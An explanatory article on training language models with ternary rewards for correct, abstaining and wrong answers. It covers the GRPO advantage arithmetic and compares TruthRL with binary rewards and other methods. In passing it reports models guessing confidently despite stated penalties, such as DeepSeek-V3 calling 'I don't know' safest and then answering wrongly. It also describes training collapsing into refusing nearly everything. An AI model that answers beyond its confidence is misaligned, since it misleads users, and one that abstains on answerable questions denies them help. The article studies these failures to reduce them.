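# Ternary rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong answers in reinforcement learning of language models

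## What is a ternary reward, and why give "I don't know" its own value?

A ternary reward is a scoring scheme for training language models that gives a correct answer the highest value, a wrong answer the lowest, and an abstention, such as "I don't know", a value in between. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses like the higher-scoring ones. The usual scheme at this stage is a binary reward, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

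Giving "I don't know" its own value is meant to reduce hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. But a model trained with a ternary reward may learn to give fewer wrong answers either by abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong or by abstaining on nearly everything.

### The training loop

A language model picks each next word partly at random, so it may give eight different responses to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation to train the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a small, typical example. It trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added to each question as a fifth option. The model wrote eight responses to every question, putting its reasoning and final letter between fixed markers. A simple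 program, the grader, extracted the letter, compared it with the answer key and assigned the reward. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then made responses more likely if they scored above the average of the eight and less likely if they scored below it. Training ran for at most 500 steps on about 8,000 examples.

The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. Two responses with the same reward get the same push, however different they are as answers, so the reward for "I don't know" matters a lot.

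### A guess with a 5% chance

Suppose a model must say in which year the railway reached a certain small town, and it knows enough about the region to narrow the date to twenty years, all equally plausible. A guess is then right 5% of the time. With a binary reward, guessing earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 on average, which is more than the 0 earned by answering "I don't know".

If all eight responses in training are guesses, the chance that at least one hits the right year is 1 − 0.95⁸, about 34%, and the algorithm then reinforces that response. An "I don't know" in such a group never scores above the average, and ties with it only when every guess fails. On questions like this one, training therefore pushes the model only towards naming a year.

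Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This holds even for a question like someone's birthday, where a blind guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The incentive to guess is stronger on a four-option test, where a random pick scores 0.25 on average and declining scores 0 (Ravikumar, 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*).

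A ternary reward (1, a, −λ) gives 1 for a correct answer, a for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty and a lies between 1 and −λ. *TruthRL* (2025) uses (1, 0, −1). With these values, the guess about the railway gets 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average, so abstaining is now much better. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and should still answer. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the chance of being right equals the answering threshold, (a + λ)/(1 + λ), which is one half here.

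### Measuring a model that can abstain

Accuracy describes a model's performance well enough if the model always answers, but a single number is not enough once it can abstain. For example, two models might face the same 100 questions. The first answers them all and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. The second gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
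|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 55% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 45% | 20% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 0% | 30% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% |
| Conditional accuracy | correct ÷ answered questions | 55% | 71% |
| Truthfulness score | accuracy − hallucination rate | 10 | 30 |

The first model has higher accuracy, but the second does better on most of the other measures. If the second model's 30 abstentions fall on 25 questions that the first got wrong and 5 that it got right, the second gave up 5 correct answers to avoid 25 wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade, though a contestant in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers would not.

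Each measure is easy to game on its own. A model that abstains on everything has a hallucination rate of zero, and one that correctly answers a single easy question and abstains on the other 99 has a conditional accuracy of 100%. Jha and colleagues also report "abstention recall", which is abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers. A model that always abstains scores 100% on it. The truthfulness score is harder to game, because the model that always abstains scores 0 and the one that answers a single question scores 1. However, this score is the average reward under (1, 0, −1), in percentage points, so a method that trains with those values trains directly for it.

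### Where the idea comes from

The idea of giving abstention its own value is much older than language models. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits C. K. Chow with proposing the cost-based model in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine either assigns an input to a class or rejects it as too uncertain. An error carries a larger penalty than a rejection, and the best rule is to accept the most probable class only when its probability exceeds a threshold that the penalties determine. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. Chow's rule assumes that the machine already has the right probabilities, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to learn how likely it is to be right from the same rewards that teach it when to abstain.

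Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, applied a ternary reward to question answering. Their program searched a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations. If the graph has no "capital of" link for France, the program might hop from France to Macron, its president, and from there to Paris, where Macron lives. In a dataset from Amazon's Alexa assistant, 15.6% of the questions had answers that the program could not reach in the hops available to it, yet earlier systems always gave an answer. Godin and colleagues added a hop to a special "no answer" node. When they rewarded that hop as much as a correct answer, the program learned to take it every time. They chose rewards of 10 for a correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong one, or (1, 0, −0.01) after dividing by ten.

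On FB15k-237, a public benchmark, the program then abstained on 42% of the questions. Accuracy fell from 24.8% to 23.5%, while the hallucination rate fell from 75% to 35%. Conditional accuracy, which Godin and colleagues call precision, rose from 24.8% to 40.1%. Results on the Alexa data were similar, as conditional accuracy rose from 16.8% to 38.9% and accuracy fell by about one point.

The penalty for a wrong answer was one hundredth the size of the reward for a correct one, so a program that judged its own odds perfectly would answer whenever it had more than a 1% chance of being right. This program was far more cautious. When Godin and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer from 10 to 0.625, which raises the threshold to about 14%, it answered almost nothing, although a version without the "no answer" hop got about a quarter of the questions right. This is probably because,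 early in training, the program hasn't yet learned to search, so nearly every path ends at a wrong entity and "no answer" looks like the best hop. The threshold describes what an ideal decision-maker would do with the three reward values, but training can produce a program that behaves differently.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination partly to the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts appear only once in that text and follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training ought to fix this, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's usual grading discourages abstaining.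 Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth, WildBench, may give some.

The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The paper also shows that, for anyone trying to maximise a score, a penalty for errors is interchangeable with credit for abstaining. For example, the best decisions are the same whether correct, abstaining and wrong answers score (1, 0, −1) or (1, 0.5, 0).

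Their argument is about the tests developers use to choose between models, so it applies to the training reward only where the two share a scoring rule. They often do, since the standard reward for checkable questions is 1 or 0. Some direct evidence suggests that training with this reward makes models worse at abstaining. Ravikumar cites a 20-dataset benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, on which fine-tuning for reasoning degraded abstention by 24% on average. The evidence is thin, because that average comes from two pairs of models.

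### Why not just state the penalty in the prompt?

Since current models follow instructions well, a simpler remedy than changing the training might be to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* on 11 leading models of 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, with an instruction to maximise the expected score. A control prompt allowed abstention without mentioning any penalty.

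On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. With a 100-point deduction for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Even a model with 96% accuracy, about the best in the group, loses an average of 3 points per question by answering everything, while always abstaining would score 0. In one GSM8K response, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a question about two salaries was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point deduction, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then submitted a wrong number. On the 1,273 medical questions of MedQA, no model abstained in any condition.

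Results differed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. So these models did respond to the penalty when the questions were hard, but much less than maximizing the expected score required.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to state their confidence as well as make a decision, again with penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 and above. At those penalties the threshold for answering is 91% or higher, but the models still answered nearly every question. GPT-5-mini scored −0.54, where abstaining scores 0. Replacing its decisions with ones based on the threshold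 and its stated confidence raised the score to −0.09. Adding an instruction to use that confidence in deciding changed almost nothing.

The results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often have useful uncertainty estimates but fail to act on them. All ten models scored below zero even after the override, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was also too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, on questions it often got wrong.

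Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule and tested them on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions and told models to abstain if no valid option remained. GPT-5 abstained on 88% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 79% and Gemini 3 Flash on 90%. These rates are high compared with those in the earlier studies, but a model should abstain on every question in this test. Kim and Jung also varied the stated penalty between 0.5 and 2 points in six models, which hardly changed the results. On questions that GPT-5-mini had reliably solved with the correct option present, it picked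 an invalid option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time as the penalty grew.

The wording of the instruction mattered more. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, GPT-5-mini's figure was 23.5%. This is limited evidence that models are indifferent to penalties, since the range of penalties was narrow and a model that notices no option is correct should abstain at any penalty. It more strongly suggests that newer models abstain readily when a prompt describes the exact situation that calls for it.

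These results seem to reflect two faults. First, models answer even when their stated confidence is too low to justify it, which Mohamadi and colleagues attribute to thousands of training steps that favoured any answer over none. Second, models overestimate their chances of being right. A model that wrongly believes it is 95% sure will answer at a penalty of 9 even if it follows the rule perfectly. A penalty in the prompt does not correct this overconfidence, but a penalty in the training reward can address both faults because it applies to every wrong answer, however sure the model was.

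Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They trained one model on competition maths problems with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stated that penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10. The abstention rates of separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty from the same list, spanned 34 points. A model trained only at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying, stated penalties.

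## How do three reward values become pressure to answer or to abstain?

For a learner that simply maximises its average reward, the three values matter only through a comparison between answering and abstaining. Suppose a model would get a certain question right with probability p. If it answers, it earns 1 with probability p and −λ otherwise, which averages p(1 + λ) − λ. If it abstains, it earns a. Answering earns more on average when

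p(1 + λ) − λ > a, that is, when p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is 0.5 at (1, 0, −1) and 0.9 at (1, 0, −9).

Adding the same constant to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward, because both expected rewards shift or scale equally. Adding λ to each value of a reward (1, a, −λ) and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and (a + λ)/(1 + λ) for an abstention, which is the threshold itself. The three values therefore affect the choice only through the position of the abstention reward between the rewards for wrong and correct answers. Raising a moves the abstention reward up and raising λ moves the wrong-answer reward down, so both raise the threshold.

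| Abstention value a, with λ = 1 | Answering threshold | Penalty λ that gives the same threshold with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.86 |

With a = 0, the penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t), the formula for betting odds. It grows quickly as t approaches 1, from 4 at a threshold of 80% to 19 at 95%.

Researchers write the same rule in several ways. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) adds λ to each reward in (1, 0, −λ), so abstaining always earns λ, while answering earns 1 + λ if correct and 0 if wrong. The expected rewards are equal when λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. The paper's small model solved 70.1% of its school-level maths training problems when it answered. At that average accuracy, the break-even penalty is about 2.3, but it is far higher on a problem the model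 nearly always solves. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold τ and gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −τ for a wrong answer, so answering earns p − τ on average. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns only 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scheme by Wu and colleagues in which the user chooses a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1. With λ = 1, the threshold is t.

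### From rewards to advantages

The training algorithm has only the rewards of a few sampled responses to each question, not p itself. For a group of G responses, GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

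Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces the reasoning that led to "I don't know". The version of the algorithm that *TruthRL* uses averages over a response's tokens, which keeps a long answer from outweighing a short abstention. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the response. The KL anchor, with a weight of 0.001, penalises drift from the starting model.

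Suppose a group of eight responses has two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers. *TruthRL*'s binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. A correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 + 0.5)/0.87 = 1.73. Under the ternary reward (1, 0, −1), the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78.

| Outcome | Number in group | Advantage, binary reward (+1, −1) | Advantage, ternary reward (1, 0, −1) |
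|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| Abstention | 3 | −0.58 | 0.16 |
| Wrong | 3 | −0.58 | −1.12 |

A binary reward of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages as +1 and −1, because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common scale. For the same reason, (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0.5, 0) give identical advantages in every group. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which shrinks all the advantages in a group of eight by about 6% without changing their signs.

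The binary reward pushes abstentions down exactly as hard as wrong answers. The ternary reward pushes abstentions slightly up and pushes wrong answers down about twice as hard as before. It also weakens the push towards correct answers, from 1.73 to 1.44, and a higher abstention value weakens it further. At a = 0.5, the advantages in this group become 1.11 for correct answers, 0.52 for abstentions and −1.26 for wrong ones. Pan and colleagues call this a coupling problem. All responses share one mean and one standard deviation, so changing the reward for abstentions also changes the advantage of every other response.

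The binary and ternary rewards differ more on a question that the model cannot answer. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four abstentions and four wrong answers. Under the binary reward, all eight score −1, which equals the mean, so the group gives no training signal. Under (1, 0, −1), the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

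### When does a group reinforce abstention?

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, a group of G responses containing n_c correct and n_w wrong answers has a mean reward of (n_c − n_w)/G. An abstention therefore scores above the mean exactly when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. The number of abstentions does not affect the sign of the mean.

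For any reward values, an abstention's advantage is positive when the success rate among answered responses, n_c/(n_c + n_w), is below (a + λ)/(1 + λ). GRPO thus applies the answering threshold to the group's observed success rate. With three correct and two wrong answers, that rate is 0.6, so GRPO discourages abstention at a = 0, where the threshold is 0.5, and encourages it at a = 0.3, where the threshold is 0.65.

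Eight responses give a noisy estimate of the success rate. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, it should abstain under (1, 0, −1). Yet in a group with five answers and three abstentions, correct answers outnumber wrong ones about 32% of the time, and the group then pushes the model towards answering. This noise averages out over many groups, at least when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Bottman and Oblomkov show that in that case the expected advantage of each option has the same sign as the difference between its average reward and the other option's, so the average update favours the same option as the threshold.

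If the model answers a question with probability h, the expected push toward answering or abstaining is proportional to h(1 − h) times the gap in average reward between the two. The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 99% of the time, so for the same reward gap the push is about 25 times weaker in the second case. It is weaker because most groups contain no abstention to compare with. A model that abstains 1% of the time produces at least one abstention in only 8% of its groups of eight responses.

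*TruthRL* classifies groups more loosely. It calls a group "pro-abstention" if it contains only abstentions and wrong answers, and "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. Under (1, 0, −1), the first label is accurate, but the second covers many groups in which training reinforces abstention. The example group above is anti-abstention because it has two correct answers, yet its abstentions have an advantage of 0.16. In a group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, the abstentions have an advantage of 0.54. The "anti-abstention" label would be exact under a binary reward, where a single correct answer puts every abstention below the mean.

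In *TruthRL*'s training curves for Llama 3.1 8B, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero with the binary reward. With the ternary reward, it stayed at a meaningful level, rising steadily in pro-abstention groups and falling in anti-abstention ones. Wei and colleagues, who developed the method, interpret this as the intended behaviour, in which the reward for abstaining adapts to the question.

The rise in pro-abstention groups is weak evidence for that, because groups are sorted by what the model happens to write. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the chance that every answer in a group is wrong is about 3% with seven answers and 36% with two. So when the model starts to abstain more on this question, more of its groups are classed as pro-abstention, and those groups contain many abstentions. The fall in anti-abstention groups is better evidence, since a model that was abstaining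 more on every question would probably also abstain more in the groups where it still got something right.

### When the size of the reward cancels out

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect in groups with only two kinds of outcome, and it matters for anyone who chooses a large penalty.

Suppose m responses earn the higher of two rewards and the other G − m earn the lower one, which is smaller by d. The higher reward is d(G − m)/G above the mean, the lower one is dm/G below it, and the standard deviation is d√(m(G − m))/G. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels d, so the higher-reward responses get an advantage of +√((G − m)/m) and the others get −√(m/(G − m)). The advantages therefore depend only on the counts and on which outcome earns more.

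In a group with seven abstentions, a single wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of −√7, about −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9, and a single correct answer gets +√7. The penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains all three outcomes, as these four groups of eight show.

| Group of eight | Advantages with λ = 1 | Advantages with λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 abstentions, 1 wrong | abstention 0.38, wrong −2.65 | the same |
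| 7 abstentions, 1 correct | correct 2.65, abstention −0.38 | the same |
| 3 correct, 4 abstentions, 1 wrong | correct 1.13, abstention −0.38, wrong −1.89 | correct 0.56, abstention 0.24, wrong −2.62 |
| 2 correct, 3 abstentions, 3 wrong | correct 1.44, abstention 0.16, wrong −1.12 | correct 0.90, abstention 0.68, wrong −1.29 |

In the third group the model was right in 75% of its attempts, which is between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, so raising the penalty turns the abstention's advantage from negative to positive. The larger penalty has no effect in the first two groups.

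This can reverse the intended pressure. With λ = 9, answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time earns 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 on average, so the model should abstain. But if it already abstains so often that most groups contain at most one answer, a lone answer gets +√7 in 70% of cases and −√7 in 30%, an average of about +1.06, so training pushes the model to answer. In such groups, training favors answering when the success rate is above one half and abstaining when it is below, regardless of the penalty.

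Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Abstention as an Action* and conclude that, when answers are rare, the algorithm treats any penalty as 1. With a penalty of 4.5, it would train the model to answer questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though the reward was meant to make it abstain on them. The paper's main result, a theory of how training can collapse into refusing everything, does not depend on the division. *TruthRL* avoids this change in penalty because its penalty is already 1. The division also overrides the chosen abstention value. With a = 0.3 and λ = 1, a lone answer still gets ±√7, and the intended threshold of 0.65 drops to 0.5.

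The chosen reward values have less influence as the model abstains more. If it abstains on a question 5% of the time, is right 45% of the time and wrong 50% of the time, about a third of its groups of eight responses contain all three outcomes, so the values still have some influence. If it abstains 95% of the time and splits the rest evenly between right and wrong answers, only 3% of groups contain all three. About a third contain any answer, and 83% of those contain exactly one.

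Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect of the division on a different task with the same structure. Their model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. When it did not follow, the model could claim that it did and receive a guaranteed reward, or try to prove that it did not and receive a larger reward if a checker accepted the attempt. The checker accepted 77% of attempts, so the two options had the same average reward when the larger reward was 1.3 times the guaranteed one. Without the division, the computed push changed direction close to that point. With it, the push changed direction where the two rewards were equal, so training would favour the attempt even when its average reward was nearly a quarter lower. This happened because rewards differed very little in groups where every attempt succeeded, and dividing by that small spread turned a slight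 preference into a strong push. They did not test this by training a model with the division.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a training experiment in which the reward encoded different confidence targets, which should have produced different abstention rates. When the algorithm divided by the group's standard deviation, the abstention curves for the different targets nearly overlapped. Leaving out the division did not consistently improve or harm the model's ability to answer. One setting of a coefficient in the reward formula, meant to stabilise training, also made the curves nearly overlap.

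Some algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO, which Che and colleagues name, don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, while RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. RLOO's result is larger by a constant factor, 8/7 in a group of eight. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group mean in training, and Terven and colleagues use the leave-one-out version.

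Without the division, a lone wrong answer among seven abstentions gets −0.875 at λ = 1 and −7.875 at λ = 9. A lone correct answer gets +0.875 at both. On the question with a 70% success rate, the average for a lone answer at λ = 9 is 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.3 × 7.875 = −1.75, so training pushes the model to abstain, as intended.

The overall scale of the rewards matters, even between rewards with the same threshold. The advantages under (1, 0.5, 0) are half the size of those under (1, 0, −1). The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, typically rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which offsets much of a uniform change in scale. But this rescaling does not change the balance between the reward and the KL anchor, so halving every reward makes the anchor relatively twice as strong. Raising λ from 1 to 19 to get a 95% threshold also widens the gap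 between a correct and a wrong answer from 2 to 20. The reward of Terven and colleagues keeps that gap at 1 for every threshold.

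## What did TruthRL do, and how did it compare with a binary reward?

Wei and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Washington, published *TruthRL* in September 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. They used GRPO to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. All the training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with up to 50 web pages attached to each. They tested the trained models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts; HotpotQA, which requires combining facts; and MuSiQue, which requires working through a chain of steps. They ran each test both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

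The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and "invalid question" if the question rested on a false premise. Models trained with a binary reward were therefore also explicitly allowed to abstain in the tests. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers against reference answers. Training used batches of 64, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. In the tests, the model always picked its most probable next token, which makes the results repeatable.

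For the binary comparison, Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, to +1 or −1.

### The binary model is the more accurate one

These results are for Llama with documents, in percent, averaged over the four benchmarks. The abstention rates and conditional accuracies follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Training | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Conditional accuracy | Truthfulness score |
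|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41 | −16.4 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52 | 4.5 |
| Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70 | 25.6 |

Out of every 100 questions, the binary model gets 7.8 more right than the ternary model, but also 28.9 more wrong because it almost never abstains. The ternary model therefore avoids 3.7 wrong answers for each correct answer it loses.

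The other three settings show the same trade.

| Setting | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: binary | Accuracy: ternary | Hallucination: untrained | Hallucination: binary | Hallucination: ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 |

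In all three, the binary reward raised accuracy but also raised the hallucination rate above that of the untrained model, because it turned abstentions into guesses, some of them wrong. The ternary reward cut the hallucination rate by more than half, but accuracy ended slightly below where it started, or about four points below for Qwen answering from memory. Only Llama with documents became both more accurate and less often wrong than before training, so the claim in *TruthRL* that the method also increases accuracy holds best for that setting.

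The paper's best-known figures are a fall in the hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and a rise in the truthfulness score from 5.3 to 37.2. They compare the ternary model with the untrained model, and cover only Llama on CRAG with documents. On the same test, the binary model had a hallucination rate of 39.5%, a truthfulness score of 20.8 and an accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 56.6% accuracy for the ternary model. Binary training therefore produced almost half of the ternary model's gain in truthfulness, but only about a sixth of its fall in hallucination. The paper's conclusion gives larger average improvements, of up to 43.4 points in truthfulness and 40.1 points in hallucination rate. Those match a comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which never abstains.

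Wei and colleagues also sampled several responses to each CRAG question and took the most common one. Before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, Llama became more accurate, abstained more and made fewer errors as they took more samples. After supervised fine-tuning or binary reinforcement learning, abstention stayed near zero however many responses they sampled.

The ternary reward had its weakest results on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks. With documents, the binary Llama answered 26.1% of the questions correctly and 73.7% wrongly. The ternary Llama answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. It made far fewer errors, but it also gave over two fifths fewer correct answers, and its truthfulness score was −0.9, slightly below the 0 it would get by never answering. Both ternary models scored below zero on MuSiQue, with and without documents.

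*KARL* (2026), by other researchers who propose a different reward, provides a partial check on TruthRL's results. It compares the early training of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions under a binary reward and a fixed ternary reward. Under the ternary reward, most of the signal about when to abstain came from groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. The paper calls the result an "abstention trap", which the model enters before it has explored correct answers. The benefit that Wei and colleagues measured may therefore depend on training with questions that the model can often answer.

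### Other ways to teach abstention

Wei and colleagues compared their method with five other kinds of training and two versions of a sixth. The first five gave these results for Llama with documents, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | −17.8 |
| RFT | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 | −15.8 |
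| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 |
| RLHF | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 | −6.6 |
| RLKF | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 1.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce reference answers, even for questions it knows nothing about. R-Tuning changes the reference answer to "I don't know" for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on its own reasoning, using a response that ends in "I don't know" for each unknown question and one that ends in the correct answer for each of the others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kind of responses people prefer, and RLKF is a variant designed to teach models to refuse questions they can't answer.

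None of the five comes near the ternary reward's score of 25.6. But the comparison puts some of them at a disadvantage because of how Wei and colleagues decided what a model doesn't know. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and counted the question as unknown only if every one was wrong. A question that the model gets right 2% of the time would be counted as known more than 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ is about 0.994, yet the best response to it under (1, 0, −1) is to abstain. R-Tuning and RFT were thus trained on labels with a far lower threshold for answering than the score uses, and some of TruthRL's lead over them may come from that difference. It can't explain the whole lead, because R-Tuning made Qwen abstain on 79% of questions when answering from memory, which is more than TruthRL did.

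TruthRL lost only two comparisons, both to R-Tuning, which abstained more often. When Qwen answered Natural Questions from memory, R-Tuning scored −0.9 and TruthRL −1.6. R-Tuning answered 11.7% of the questions correctly and 12.6% wrongly, while TruthRL answered 23.5% correctly and 25.0% wrongly. Both were right in about 48% of the answers they gave, just under the 50% needed to break even, so the model that answered less often lost fewer points. The same happened on MuSiQue, where R-Tuning scored −0.7 by abstaining on more than 96% of the questions and TruthRL scored −1.7. A user who wanted answers would probably prefer TruthRL in both cases.

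The remaining alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The better response was "I don't know" for unknown questions and a correct answer for the others, and the worse response was always a wrong answer. Llama trained with documents on a fixed set of these pairs had an average truthfulness score of −10.1. Wei and colleagues then repeated the process, building new pairs from the latest model before each round. The score rose to −4.4, −0.1 and 12.6 over three rounds, then dropped to −2.0 in the fourth.

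The third round was the strongest alternative to TruthRL in the paper. Its accuracy was 44.3%, nearly the same as TruthRL's 44.4%, but its hallucination rate was 31.7%, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to learning online, from responses the current model has just written. That is plausible, and the fall in the fourth round shows that the repeated version can be unstable. But the pairs still use the strict definition of an unknown question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of online learning.

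### Larger models, other judges and GPT-5

Wei and colleagues also applied the ternary reward to models of other sizes. The table compares six models on CRAG before and after training. Each accuracy is the sum of the published truthfulness score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Hallucination rate, before → after | Truthfulness score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
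| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 → 48.9 | 45.1 → 21.5 | 1.9 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1 → 38.1 | 45.4 → 16.2 | −0.3 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 10.6 → 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 5.3 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 18.2 | 29.1 → 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5 → 57.9 | 26.4 → 17.3 | 32.1 → 40.6 |

All six models improved, but the two largest gained about 9 to 11 points of truthfulness, compared with 22 to 32 for the others. Llama 3.1 8B, which produced the headline figures, gained the most. The larger models gave fewer wrong answers to begin with, and all six ended up with hallucination rates between 16% and 22%. These gains are measured against the models before training, so they don't show how much of the improvement a binary reward would have produced at each size.

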